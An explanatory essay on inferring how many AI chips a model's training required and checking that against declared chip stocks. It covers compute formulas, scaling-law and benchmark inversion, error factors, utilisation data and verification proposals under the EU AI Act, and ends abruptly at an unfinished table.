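# How many AI chips a model's training required, and when that estimate contradicts a declared stock

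## The calculation and the question it is meant to answer

Companies train large AI models by running thousands of specialised processors (AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs) together for weeks or months. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a very large body of data, and this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Once a company has released a model, an outsider can estimate that amount, and from it roughly how many chips the company must have used.

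The estimate becomes useful when somebody has made a claim about chips. Suppose a company releases a model, and the company or its government has earlier declared that it holds so many chips of such a type. Could those chips have trained that model? If they plainly could not, the declaration looks false. But the estimate is a rough one, so the analyst first has to ask whether the estimate is at fault. (The company may also have rented chips that it does not own, which a declaration may or may not cover.)

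### Totals, rates and the other inputs

The *training compute* of a model is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 4 followed by 25 zeros. *Inferred training compute* is an outsider's estimate of this total, based on the finished model and public information.

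FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while chip makers quote a rate, FLOP per second. People easily confuse the two, partly because many write the rate as "FLOPS". The total is like the length of a journey, and the rate is like the speed of travel.

A chip's *peak throughput* is the highest rate it can reach according to its specification. For Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, that is 989 trillion operations per second, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, in 16-bit arithmetic. The rate depends on *precision*, the number format in which the chip does its arithmetic. BF16 is a 16-bit format and FP8 is an 8-bit one. Erben and colleagues note that halving the bits typically doubles the rate, so looking up a chip's peak throughput requires first knowing or guessing the precision.

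*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would limit both the total computation used in a training run and the rate of computation available outside monitored facilities. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of computing capacity, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, together outside those facilities. The rate limit would help enforce the limit on the total, because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed and nearly six at a more realistic 35% of peak.

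No training run keeps its chips at peak throughput. Chips wait for data from memory and for one another, and failures sometimes force the run to restart. *Utilisation* is the share of peak throughput that a run achieves, averaged over the whole run, including interruptions. The average includes interruptions because they can lower the figure noticeably. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its run reached 21% on Nvidia's newer B300 chips in steady operation, but only 18% once the average included the slow warm-up after each restart. The 18% covers only training steps that ran, so any hours in which the chips stood idle would lower it further.

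Chips often repeat some arithmetic to save memory, and the Beam developers leave these repeats out when they measure utilisation. An analyst who uses such a figure has to leave the repeats out of the training compute too, or the estimated chip count will be too high.

*Duration* is the calendar time from the start to the end of the training run. *Declared stock* is the number and type of chips that a company or state says it holds.

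### From operations to chips

Multiply the number of chips by the peak throughput of each, then by the utilisation, then by the duration in seconds, and the product is the training compute:

C = N × P × U × T

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, P peak throughput in FLOP per second, U utilisation and T duration in seconds. The European Commission (2025) prints the same formula, with other letters, in its guidelines for companies that have to report compute under EU law. One of its worked cases is a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The 50% is an assumption, though. At 35% the same hours would give 4.6 × 10²³.

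The outsider with a declaration to check wants N, so the formula has to be turned round:

N = C / (P × U × T)

This is the *required chip count*. Engineers use the formula this way when they plan a purchase. For example, *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), which concerns training robots on data from a working fleet, solves it for the number of accelerators needed to process thirty days of data in thirty days. Unlike a planner, who chooses the deadline and knows the model's size, an outsider has to infer both.

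Take a model with a training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its maker trained it on H100s in BF16, at 35% utilisation, over 85 days.

- Each chip delivers 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35, or about 3.46 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
- Eighty-five days are 7,344,000 seconds, so over the run each chip performs about 2.54 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- Dividing 10²⁵ by 2.54 × 10²¹ gives 3,934 chips.

The estimate is about 4,000 chips, rounded because the inputs are not precise enough to justify four digits. The run takes about 8 million chip-hours, the unit in which data centres bill.

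A declaration has to name the type of chip because the count depends heavily on it. The same run would need about 12,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, which peak at 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1,700 B300s, if these chips also reached 35% of their peak, which they may not. At the 18% in the Beam report, the run would need about 3,400 B300s, roughly twice as many.

Suppose the maker has declared 1,000 H100s. With N fixed at 1,000, the analyst can solve for one of the other quantities and check whether the result is believable. Finishing the training in 85 days in BF16 would require a utilisation of 138%, which is impossible. At 35% utilisation the run would take 334 days, which is slow but possible. So a small declared stock contradicts the model only if the analyst has independent reason to think that the run did not last most of a year. A large declared stock is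 not grounds for suspicion, because a company with 20,000 H100s could easily have trained this model on a fifth of them while the rest served customers or ran experiments.

### Why the answer is an interval

The estimate of four thousand chips is correct if all the inputs are right, but an outsider can seldom be sure of any of them. Companies often publish neither the training compute nor the length of the run. Utilisation alone typically ranges from 20% to 60%, according to Erben and colleagues.

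Even the company does not know exactly how much compute it used. The European Commission accepts a provider's figure if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. Even if peak throughput, utilisation and duration were known perfectly, that margin would make the estimate in the example range from about 2,750 to about 5,100 H100s, and an outsider's range will be wider.

Errors in this kind of calculation are asymmetric, so the result cannot be accurately written as 4,000 chips plus or minus a single number. If the analyst thinks utilisation was 35%, give or take 20 percentage points, the run needed 2,500 chips at 55% utilisation and 9,200 at 15%. The range extends about 1,400 chips below the central estimate and more than 5,000 above it.

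Errors are much better behaved as factors. If the true utilisation was half of what the analyst assumed, the required chip count doubles, and if it was twice as high, the count halves. The same holds for peak throughput and duration. Training compute works the other way round, so that doubling it doubles the count. In every case an input that is wrong by some factor makes the chip count wrong by exactly that factor, whatever the values of the other inputs. Logarithms make the reason visible:

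log N = log C − log P − log U − log T

On a logarithmic scale, multiplication and division become addition and subtraction, so an error by a given factor is the same distance whether the estimate is too high or too low.

An *error factor* expresses this in one number. Multiplying and dividing an estimate by it gives the 90% interval, the range that should contain the true value nine times in ten, with a 5% chance that the true value is above the range and a 5% chance that it is below. An error factor of 3 around 1,000 chips gives 333 to 3,000. A plus-or-minus range with the same upper end would be 1,000 ± 2,000, which puts the lower end at minus 1,000 chips. The choice of notation matters for outside estimates because their errors are not small. For small errors it hardly matters, since dividing by 1.3 takes off 23%, which is not far from the Commission's 30%.

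If we assume an error factor of 2, for now only as an illustration, the example's estimate of 4,000 H100s becomes a range of 2,000 to 8,000. A declared stock of 3,000 H100s is a quarter below the central estimate but within this range, so it is compatible with the estimate.

### Who would make the comparison

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task, under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount in the example above. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has exceeded or will exceed that threshold. Providers must also document their models' compute, training time and energy consumption, and hand this information over on request.

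These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

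Some developers now publish this calculation voluntarily. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained on A100s, multiplies the chip's peak throughput by the utilisation measured in each training phase and adds up the phases. The total is 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/175 of the EU's threshold.

The AI Act does not require anyone to declare a stock of chips, so a regulator who suspects under-reporting would start from reported compute. Erben and colleagues suggest asking each provider for two estimates, one from its hardware and one from the design of the model, and treating an implausible gap (they mention a factor of ten) as evidence that something is wrong. For models above the threshold, the Commission wants providers to include in the reported total the computation that generated any non-public synthetic training data, even samples they later discarded. That work may have happened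 months earlier or on other chips, in which case dividing the whole total by the length of the training run will overstate the number of chips the run needed.

The United States once had something closer to a chip declaration. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report the existence and location of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

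Agreements under which states would declare their chips to one another have only been proposed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early proposal with a Verifier, such as a government, and a Prover, who trains models and will break the rules only if the breach can be hidden. Chips would occasionally record snapshots of the model in their memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips. This sampling is of little use if the Prover owns chips that the inspectors don't know about. Shavit therefore proposes that chip-producing countries track every chip through the supply chain, so that nobody can secretly buy chips and leave them undeclared.

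Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors visit data centres and count the chips that the owners report. The owners would then account for how the chips had been used and show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. For the model in the example, the verifier would look for 8 million H100-hours that the owners had not accounted for.

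*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also starts with declarations, then turns to whether anyone has used undeclared computing power. It covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for multiple months, a threshold that 4,000 H100s running for 85 days barely meets. Many of the devices its scheme relies on do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat. Scher and colleagues come closest to a legal text with their draft treaty, but they concede that the political will to adopt it is missing.

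Any such agreement would depend heavily on declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven included a registry of chip locations, and five included some reporting of compute use. New chips can enter a registry as they leave the factory, but owners would have to declare most existing chips when they join, and outside records can only partly check those declarations. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed only to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. An undeclared 4,000 chips would be less than a thousandth of those 4.5 million, which is one reason to try working backwards from the models instead.

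## How training compute is inferred from a finished model, and how far the estimates miss

The example above started from a known training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who has only the finished model must first estimate that figure, and any error in the estimate carries over in full to the chip count.

An analyst can calculate how many operations training took from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Where that information is missing, the analyst can measure how well the model predicts text or scores on standard tests, and work out how much compute earlier models needed to do as well. The first method is by far the most accurate, but it depends on facts that many companies keep secret.

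### Counting operations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts each next token, and the software then adjusts the parameters so that the next prediction will be better. The prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

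C ≈ 6 × n × D

where n is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. (Researchers usually write this as 6ND, but N is already the number of chips.) If the model in the example has 100 billion active parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 16.7 trillion tokens.

Erben and colleagues count only active parameters in the formula because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, using the total would make the estimate eight times too high.

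Some companies publish a model's weights, the learned values of its parameters, so anyone can count the parameters exactly. The accompanying code shows how many are active. The factor of 6 in the simple formula is fairly reliable too. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from that formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. The detailed calculation includes the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. Meta did only about 5% of the training on very long texts, of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula would underestimate the compute by more for a model trained mostly on texts of that length.

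For small models, the formula can instead overestimate compute. *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the public database of AI models run by the research organisation Epoch AI, works through the original Transformer, the design today's language models build on, layer by layer and arrives at about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The simple formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, or 37% more, mainly because nearly a third of that model's 213 million parameters are in tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. These tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters in large models.

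Published figures also differ in how they count operations. Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chip makers do when they quote speeds, but some sources count the pair as one. An analyst who overlooks this difference is wrong by a factor of two.

When the weights are public, nearly all the remaining error comes from the number of training tokens. Developers sometimes disclose this number, but the analyst still has to check whether it is the size of the dataset or the number of tokens processed, because developers may go through the same data more than once. If a dataset of 5 trillion tokens is used three times, D is 15 trillion.

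If the developer discloses nothing, the analyst has to guess the number of training tokens from similar models. Suppose those models used between 5 and 50 trillion tokens. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 16 trillion, and that guess could be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction.

Epoch AI's guide lists no way to read the number of training tokens from a model's weights, and nobody appears to have demonstrated such a method on a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time).

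### Inverting a scaling law

The amount of training data does affect something an outsider may be able to measure, namely how well the model predicts text. Researchers express this as the *loss*, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for the loss that a model of a given size reaches with a given amount of data. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

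L = 1.69 + 406.4 / n^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset are, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss and shrink as parameters and data grow.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. To find the best split, substitute D = C / 6n into the law and look for the n that gives the lowest loss. This is the *compute-optimal* size. It grows in proportion to C^0.452, where 0.452 is 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28). The parameter term is proportional to n^−0.34, so it falls as C^−0.154, and at the optimum the data term falls at the same rate. For compute-optimal models, therefore:

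reducible loss ∝ C^−0.154

To infer compute from loss, an analyst has to invert this relation, which makes C proportional to the reducible loss raised to the power −6.5. Such a large exponent magnifies errors. If the analyst's figure for the reducible loss is 10% too low, the inferred compute is 2.0 times too high, and if the figure is 10% too high, the compute is too low by a factor of 1.9.

A 10% error in the reducible loss is easy to make because that loss is a small part of the total. The example model, with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens, is close to compute-optimal under the Chinchilla law. Its predicted loss is 1.846, of which only 0.156 is reducible. A tenth of that is 0.016, less than 1% of the total loss. To estimate compute within a factor of two, the analyst therefore needs to know both the measured loss and the irreducible loss of 1.69 to within 1%.

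That is hard to do from outside. The law's constants hold for one kind of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, and the same model will have a different loss on other text. Measuring the loss also requires the probability the model gives each token, which a company may not reveal if it offers the model only as an online service. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published losses for their own models, but each tested them on its own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's article, this means one can compare how fast the two companies' losses fell but not the losses themselves.

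The uncertainty grows when a developer trains a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal, as many do because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about twenty times the compute-optimal number, the law predicts a loss of 1.936, with 0.162 from the parameter term and 0.084 from the data term. Doubling the tokens would lower the loss by 0.015. If the weights are public, the analyst knows the parameter term, but even a small error in the loss leaves a wide range of possible token counts.

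| Error in the total loss | Token counts that fit the measurement |
|---|---|
| 1% either way | 7 to 38 trillion |
| 2% either way | 4 to 136 trillion |
| 5% either way | 1 trillion or more, with no upper limit |

The last row has no upper limit because its range of possible losses extends down to 1.839. Under the law, a model of this size would have a loss of 1.852 even with unlimited data, so no number of tokens is too large to fit. The row still has a lower limit because a model trained on much less than a trillion tokens would have had a loss above the whole range.

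The lower limit is the useful one for checking a declaration, because the suspicion is that the declared chips were too few. But the limit is weak, because a trillion tokens correspond to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of what this run took. The limit also assumes that the company's training methods were no better than those used to derive the law.

### Inverting benchmark scores

For many commercial models, outsiders know neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens, and they cannot measure the loss. They can still give the model standard tests, known as benchmarks, and compare its scores with those of other models. Epoch AI's procedure is roughly this:

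1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against training compute.
3. On each curve, find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question.
4. Leave out some of the scores and repeat the calculation, to check that the results are reasonable.
5. Combine the result with any other information about the developer's computing resources.

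Someone checking a declaration has to skip the last step. Otherwise they would estimate the company's compute from the chips it supposedly has, and then use that estimate to judge how many chips it has.

Because the curves are S-shaped, scores near the top or bottom of a benchmark give poor estimates of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 97% to 98% changes the inferred compute about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. A model that gets nearly everything right could have been trained with slightly more compute than its rivals or with far more.

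Combining benchmarks of different difficulty helps with this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. The first version of GPT-4 stands at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then relate capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln C + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. To measure k separately from b, they compared models of different sizes within the same generation of Meta's Llama models, which share their methods and data. Across three generations, k averaged 0.168. With that value, a difference of 0.1 in capability, about what the leading models gained every two months, corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in compute. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the generations, and each generation had only four models.

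A single scale also ignores differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An analyst who relied heavily on coding tests would therefore tend to overestimate Anthropic's compute. Access to tools such as a web browser also raises scores without extra training, so the analyst has to test all models under the same conditions.

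### How large the errors are

Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database as confident, likely or speculative. These grades correspond to 90% intervals with error factors of 3, 10 and 31 respectively. The table applies these factors to the estimate of 4,000 H100s, treating peak throughput, utilisation and duration as if they were known exactly.

| Grade | Error factor | Range around 4,000 chips | What puts an estimate there |
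|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 1,300 to 12,000 | The developer reported the figure, or enough to calculate it with at most a minor assumption |
| Likely | 10 | 400 to 40,000 | Important details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 | 130 to 124,000 | The main inputs are themselves guesses within a credible range |

Epoch AI can still grade an estimate "confident" without a reported figure for utilisation, because it puts the typical range for language models at a narrow 30% to 50%. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, gets a lower grade. Its developers reported that they trained it for a week on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, but not which precision they used or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for AI arithmetic, and those details could change the estimate by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand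 reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

The grade reflects whichever of training compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain, so an estimate of compute may be more certain than its grade indicates. With good information, the errors can be well below a factor of three. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison in which estimates from hardware and estimates from operation counting differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs.

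That agreement is encouraging, but it comes from models whose developers had disclosed a good deal. DeepSeek-V3 is one of the few large models for which outsiders can estimate compute both by counting operations and from hardware. Analysts cannot compare the two for a company under suspicion, because the hardware estimate requires the number of chips. They can count operations if the company has published the weights, and otherwise must use loss or benchmarks. The likely error is then closer to a factor of 10 or 31 than to a factor of 2.

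### Why estimates from performance tend to be too high

Random errors partly cancel out over many models, but biases do not. If estimates are systematically too high, more honest companies will be falsely accused of hiding chips, and if they are too low, companies that do hide chips will escape notice.

Better training methods are probably the largest source of overestimates. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If so, an analyst whose curve comes from models a year older than the one in question will overestimate its compute sixfold, or 36-fold if the models are two years older. In the example, the one-year-old curve would give an estimate of 24,000 chips instead of 4,000, so a company that had truthfully declared 5,000 H100s would appear to have concealed most of its stock.

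An analyst could divide the estimate by six for each year of the curve's age, but that rate is very uncertain. The results of Ho and colleagues range from no reduction at all to a fiftyfold reduction per year, largely because k is uncertain. The reduction is about fourfold judging by the Llama 2 models and about twentyfold judging by the Llama 3.1 models. Even with a curve only a year old, the corrected estimate could be six times too low or eight times too high.

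The saving may also depend on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a mixture of experts needs 1.1 times less compute than a conventional model in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but four times less in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A correction derived from small models would then be too small for large ones. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate at every scale because they do not have enough data to test the alternative.

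Epoch AI therefore fits the curves only to models with similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This works as long as some developers publish the compute used for their recent models, but most of the largest developers do not.

Estimates from loss have the same bias. OpenAI has published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. oaoage lists a loss of about 0.876 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so a year at the new rate would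 lower the loss from that level by 18%. Under the Chinchilla exponent, that fall would require 3.6 times as much compute if all of the loss were reducible, and more if any of it were not.

Some of that increase may be real. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and caught up within months, while also applying two years of accumulated research. The loss alone does not show how much of its fall came from more compute and how much from better methods. An analyst would underestimate the number of chips by attributing the whole fall to better methods, or overestimate it by attributing the whole fall to compute.

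Distillation can also make a model seem to have used more training compute than it did. A small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", which can be much more efficient than learning from ordinary text alone. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI report that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of BERT's training compute. An analyst who judged DistilBERT by its performance would have assigned it nearly as much compute as BERT, about thirty times too much. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation of algorithmic progress for this reason.

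Reinforcement learning causes errors of a similar size. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. The same writers guess that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, using less than 10% extra compute. The additional training, along with more time to reason before answering, raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, from 48% to 77%. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, o1 is 0.51 above GPT-4o. With k at 0.168, that gap implies 21 times as much compute, whereas the writers' guess implies less than 1.1 times as much.

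Pretraining loss would not mislead the analyst in this case, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In the figures that oaoage reproduces, GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, about 0.904. Loss and benchmarks can even rank two runs in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, which suggests that GPT-4.5's run was larger, but it scores 137 on a capability index to o3's 149, which suggests that its run was smaller.

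Developers seldom publish figures that would let anyone check outside estimates, but Anthropic partly did so in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning.

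Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing the company's training compute would help competitors. He also used the disclosure to argue that the compute threshold for regulating large developers' models should be 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶, which would bring more Claude models under regulation. Both points make it less likely that the company understated its compute to look good. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he has no access to their data. If he is right, estimates for Claude models would still be too high after a correction for average industry-wide progress.

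Vladimir Nesov, an outside analyst commenting on backslashN's post, had estimated the training compute of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had inferred the models' size partly from Anthropic's prices for using them, with assumptions about its profit margin and how efficiently its chips ran the models. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion, and from 120 training tokens per parameter to 60. With the new figures, the formula gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the old estimate. The parameter count fell by a factor of 1.4 and the total number of training tokens by a factor of 2.9.

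The correction cut the compute estimate fourfold but only halved the chip count, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. This is because Nesov now assumed 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, and an H100 performs half as many operations per second in 16-bit. The new figures are still guesses, since Anthropic did not say which models had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What operation counting leaves out

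Operation counting, by contrast, tends to underestimate compute. It is accurate for the tokens the analyst knows about, but a published token count usually covers only pretraining. If the developer did a lot of other work, the calculation leaves it out, so it may not reveal that the company used more chips than it declared.

Reinforcement learning is the most important omission. The model generates many attempts at each task and is then trained on them. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes about 6 more, but the pretraining count includes none of these tokens. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the underlying model, according to Epoch AI. Leaving it out makes the estimate of total compute about 17% too low, which is small compared with the other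 errors.

For newer models the gap may be larger. According to the same article, compute for reinforcement learning was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace could not last long, but the article suggested that reinforcement learning might soon take up most of the training compute of frontier models. If it took up half, an estimate based only on pretraining tokens would be too low by a factor of two.

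Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, offer some evidence that developers have good reason to shift compute toward reinforcement learning. They trained small models to play chess and varied how they divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. These percentages may not carry over to frontier models, because the models were tiny and the task was narrow. However, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text also learned faster from reinforcement learning after longer pretraining.

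Generating synthetic data, which is training text produced by another model, can also add to the total. For Microsoft's phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o generated this text, using compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget, which Epoch AI considers an unusually large share. Whether an analyst should count this compute depends on whose chips were used.

Distillation raises the same question. Operation counting gives the right answer for the student's own training, however capable the student is. But if the developer also trained the teacher, the count misses what may be a much larger run. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger model called Behemoth. A company could train a teacher on undeclared chips, keep it private, and release only a student whose training fits easily within the declared stock. Operation counting would then reveal no discrepancy.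 The student's benchmark scores might look suspiciously high for its compute, but a company could also get such scores without undeclared chips, through better training methods or by using another company's model as the teacher.

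## Utilisation, precision and duration

Even with a good estimate of training compute, the analyst still has to divide it by peak throughput per chip, utilisation and duration to get the number of chips. The example assumed all three, with H100s running in BF16 at 35% utilisation for 85 days.

### Utilisation

Engineers usually calculate utilisation from training speed. They multiply the number of tokens the cluster processes per second by 6 FLOP per active parameter, then divide by the chips' combined peak throughput. The result is called model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. It includes only the arithmetic that the model needs, so a chip can be busy all day and still reach only 40%. The peak also assumes the chip's highest clock speed, but Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that the chip keeps adjusting its clock to limit power and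 heat.

Epoch AI gives a typical utilisation range of 30% to 50%, which corresponds to between 2,750 and 4,600 H100s in the example. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20% to 60%, which corresponds to between 2,300 and 6,900.

The best-known case is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which reached 41% utilisation in pretraining and 38% in the later stage with very long texts, according to Patel and Nishball's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025). Reports on other models give either the utilisation or the throughput per chip, from which utilisation can be calculated. These include *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), on a model by Nvidia and Microsoft, and *Cosmos 3* (2026), on Nvidia models that generate images and video. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes Nvidia's training software and gives benchmarks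 for several chips. The GB200 and GB300 in the table belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100.

| Model | Chips | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | 2,240 to 3,360 A100s | 40% falling to 36% |
| EngGPT2, all stages | up to 512 A100s | about 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B, mixture of experts (benchmark) | 256 H100s | 32% |
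| Cosmos 3 Nano | 1,024 GB200s | 23% |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 2,048 GB200s | 30% |
| Beam, mixture of experts | 6,144 GB300s | 21% in steady operation |

Most recent figures are at or below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. An analyst who assumes 40% utilisation for a 2026 mixture-of-experts model trained on Blackwell chips will probably underestimate the number of chips.

Much of the loss comes from communication. In a mixture of experts, the sub-networks sit on different chips, so each token's data must travel to the chosen experts and back. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites a Meta measurement in which A100s delivered 160 trillion FLOP per second on a conventional ("dense") model and 115 trillion on a mixture of experts,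 or 51% and 37% of peak. The gap can be larger on newer chips. In 8-bit benchmarks on GB200s, Nvidia reached 1,960 trillion per chip with the dense Llama 3.1 405B but 1,048 trillion with DeepSeek-V3.

Limited memory reduces utilisation further. Each chip needs the intermediate results from the prediction until the software has worked out the adjustments. If they do not fit in memory, the chip discards them and calculates them again. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which recalculating everything freed nearly two thirds of this memory but reduced throughput by about a fifth. MFU does not count the repeated arithmetic, so the same slowdown would lower a run's MFU from 35% to 28%.

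Training on long texts strains memory and communication between chips. Beam's utilisation fell to 13.7% when its developers trained it on texts of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% at 512,000. They don't count the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is much larger in long texts, so part of the fall comes from how they measure utilisation.

Hardware failures can waste very little training time or a great deal. During the Llama 3.1 405B run, failures stopped training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that Meta lost only 2.1% of the time to saving progress and recovering, which lowered utilisation by about one percentage point.

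Beam's developers lost far more. They had to recover the run 103 times in 21.9 days, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the slow return to full speed. They used the cluster for other purposes for another 1.7 days. Only 77% of the time went into steps that contributed to the final model, although this rose to 92% in the last few days, after a batch of fixes. New hardware may explain part of such losses. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 2,048 brand-new B300s, with intermittent faults that firmware updates gradually reduced.

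### Subtracting downtime only once

Some utilisation figures include downtime and others do not. An analyst has to combine a figure that includes downtime with the calendar length of the run, and a figure that excludes it with the productive time only.

Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by what 6,144 chips could have done at peak throughput in 21.9 days gives a utilisation of 12.8% for the whole run, well below the 18% that *Beam Model Technical Report* reports for the steps that ran.

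| Utilisation used | Time used | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|
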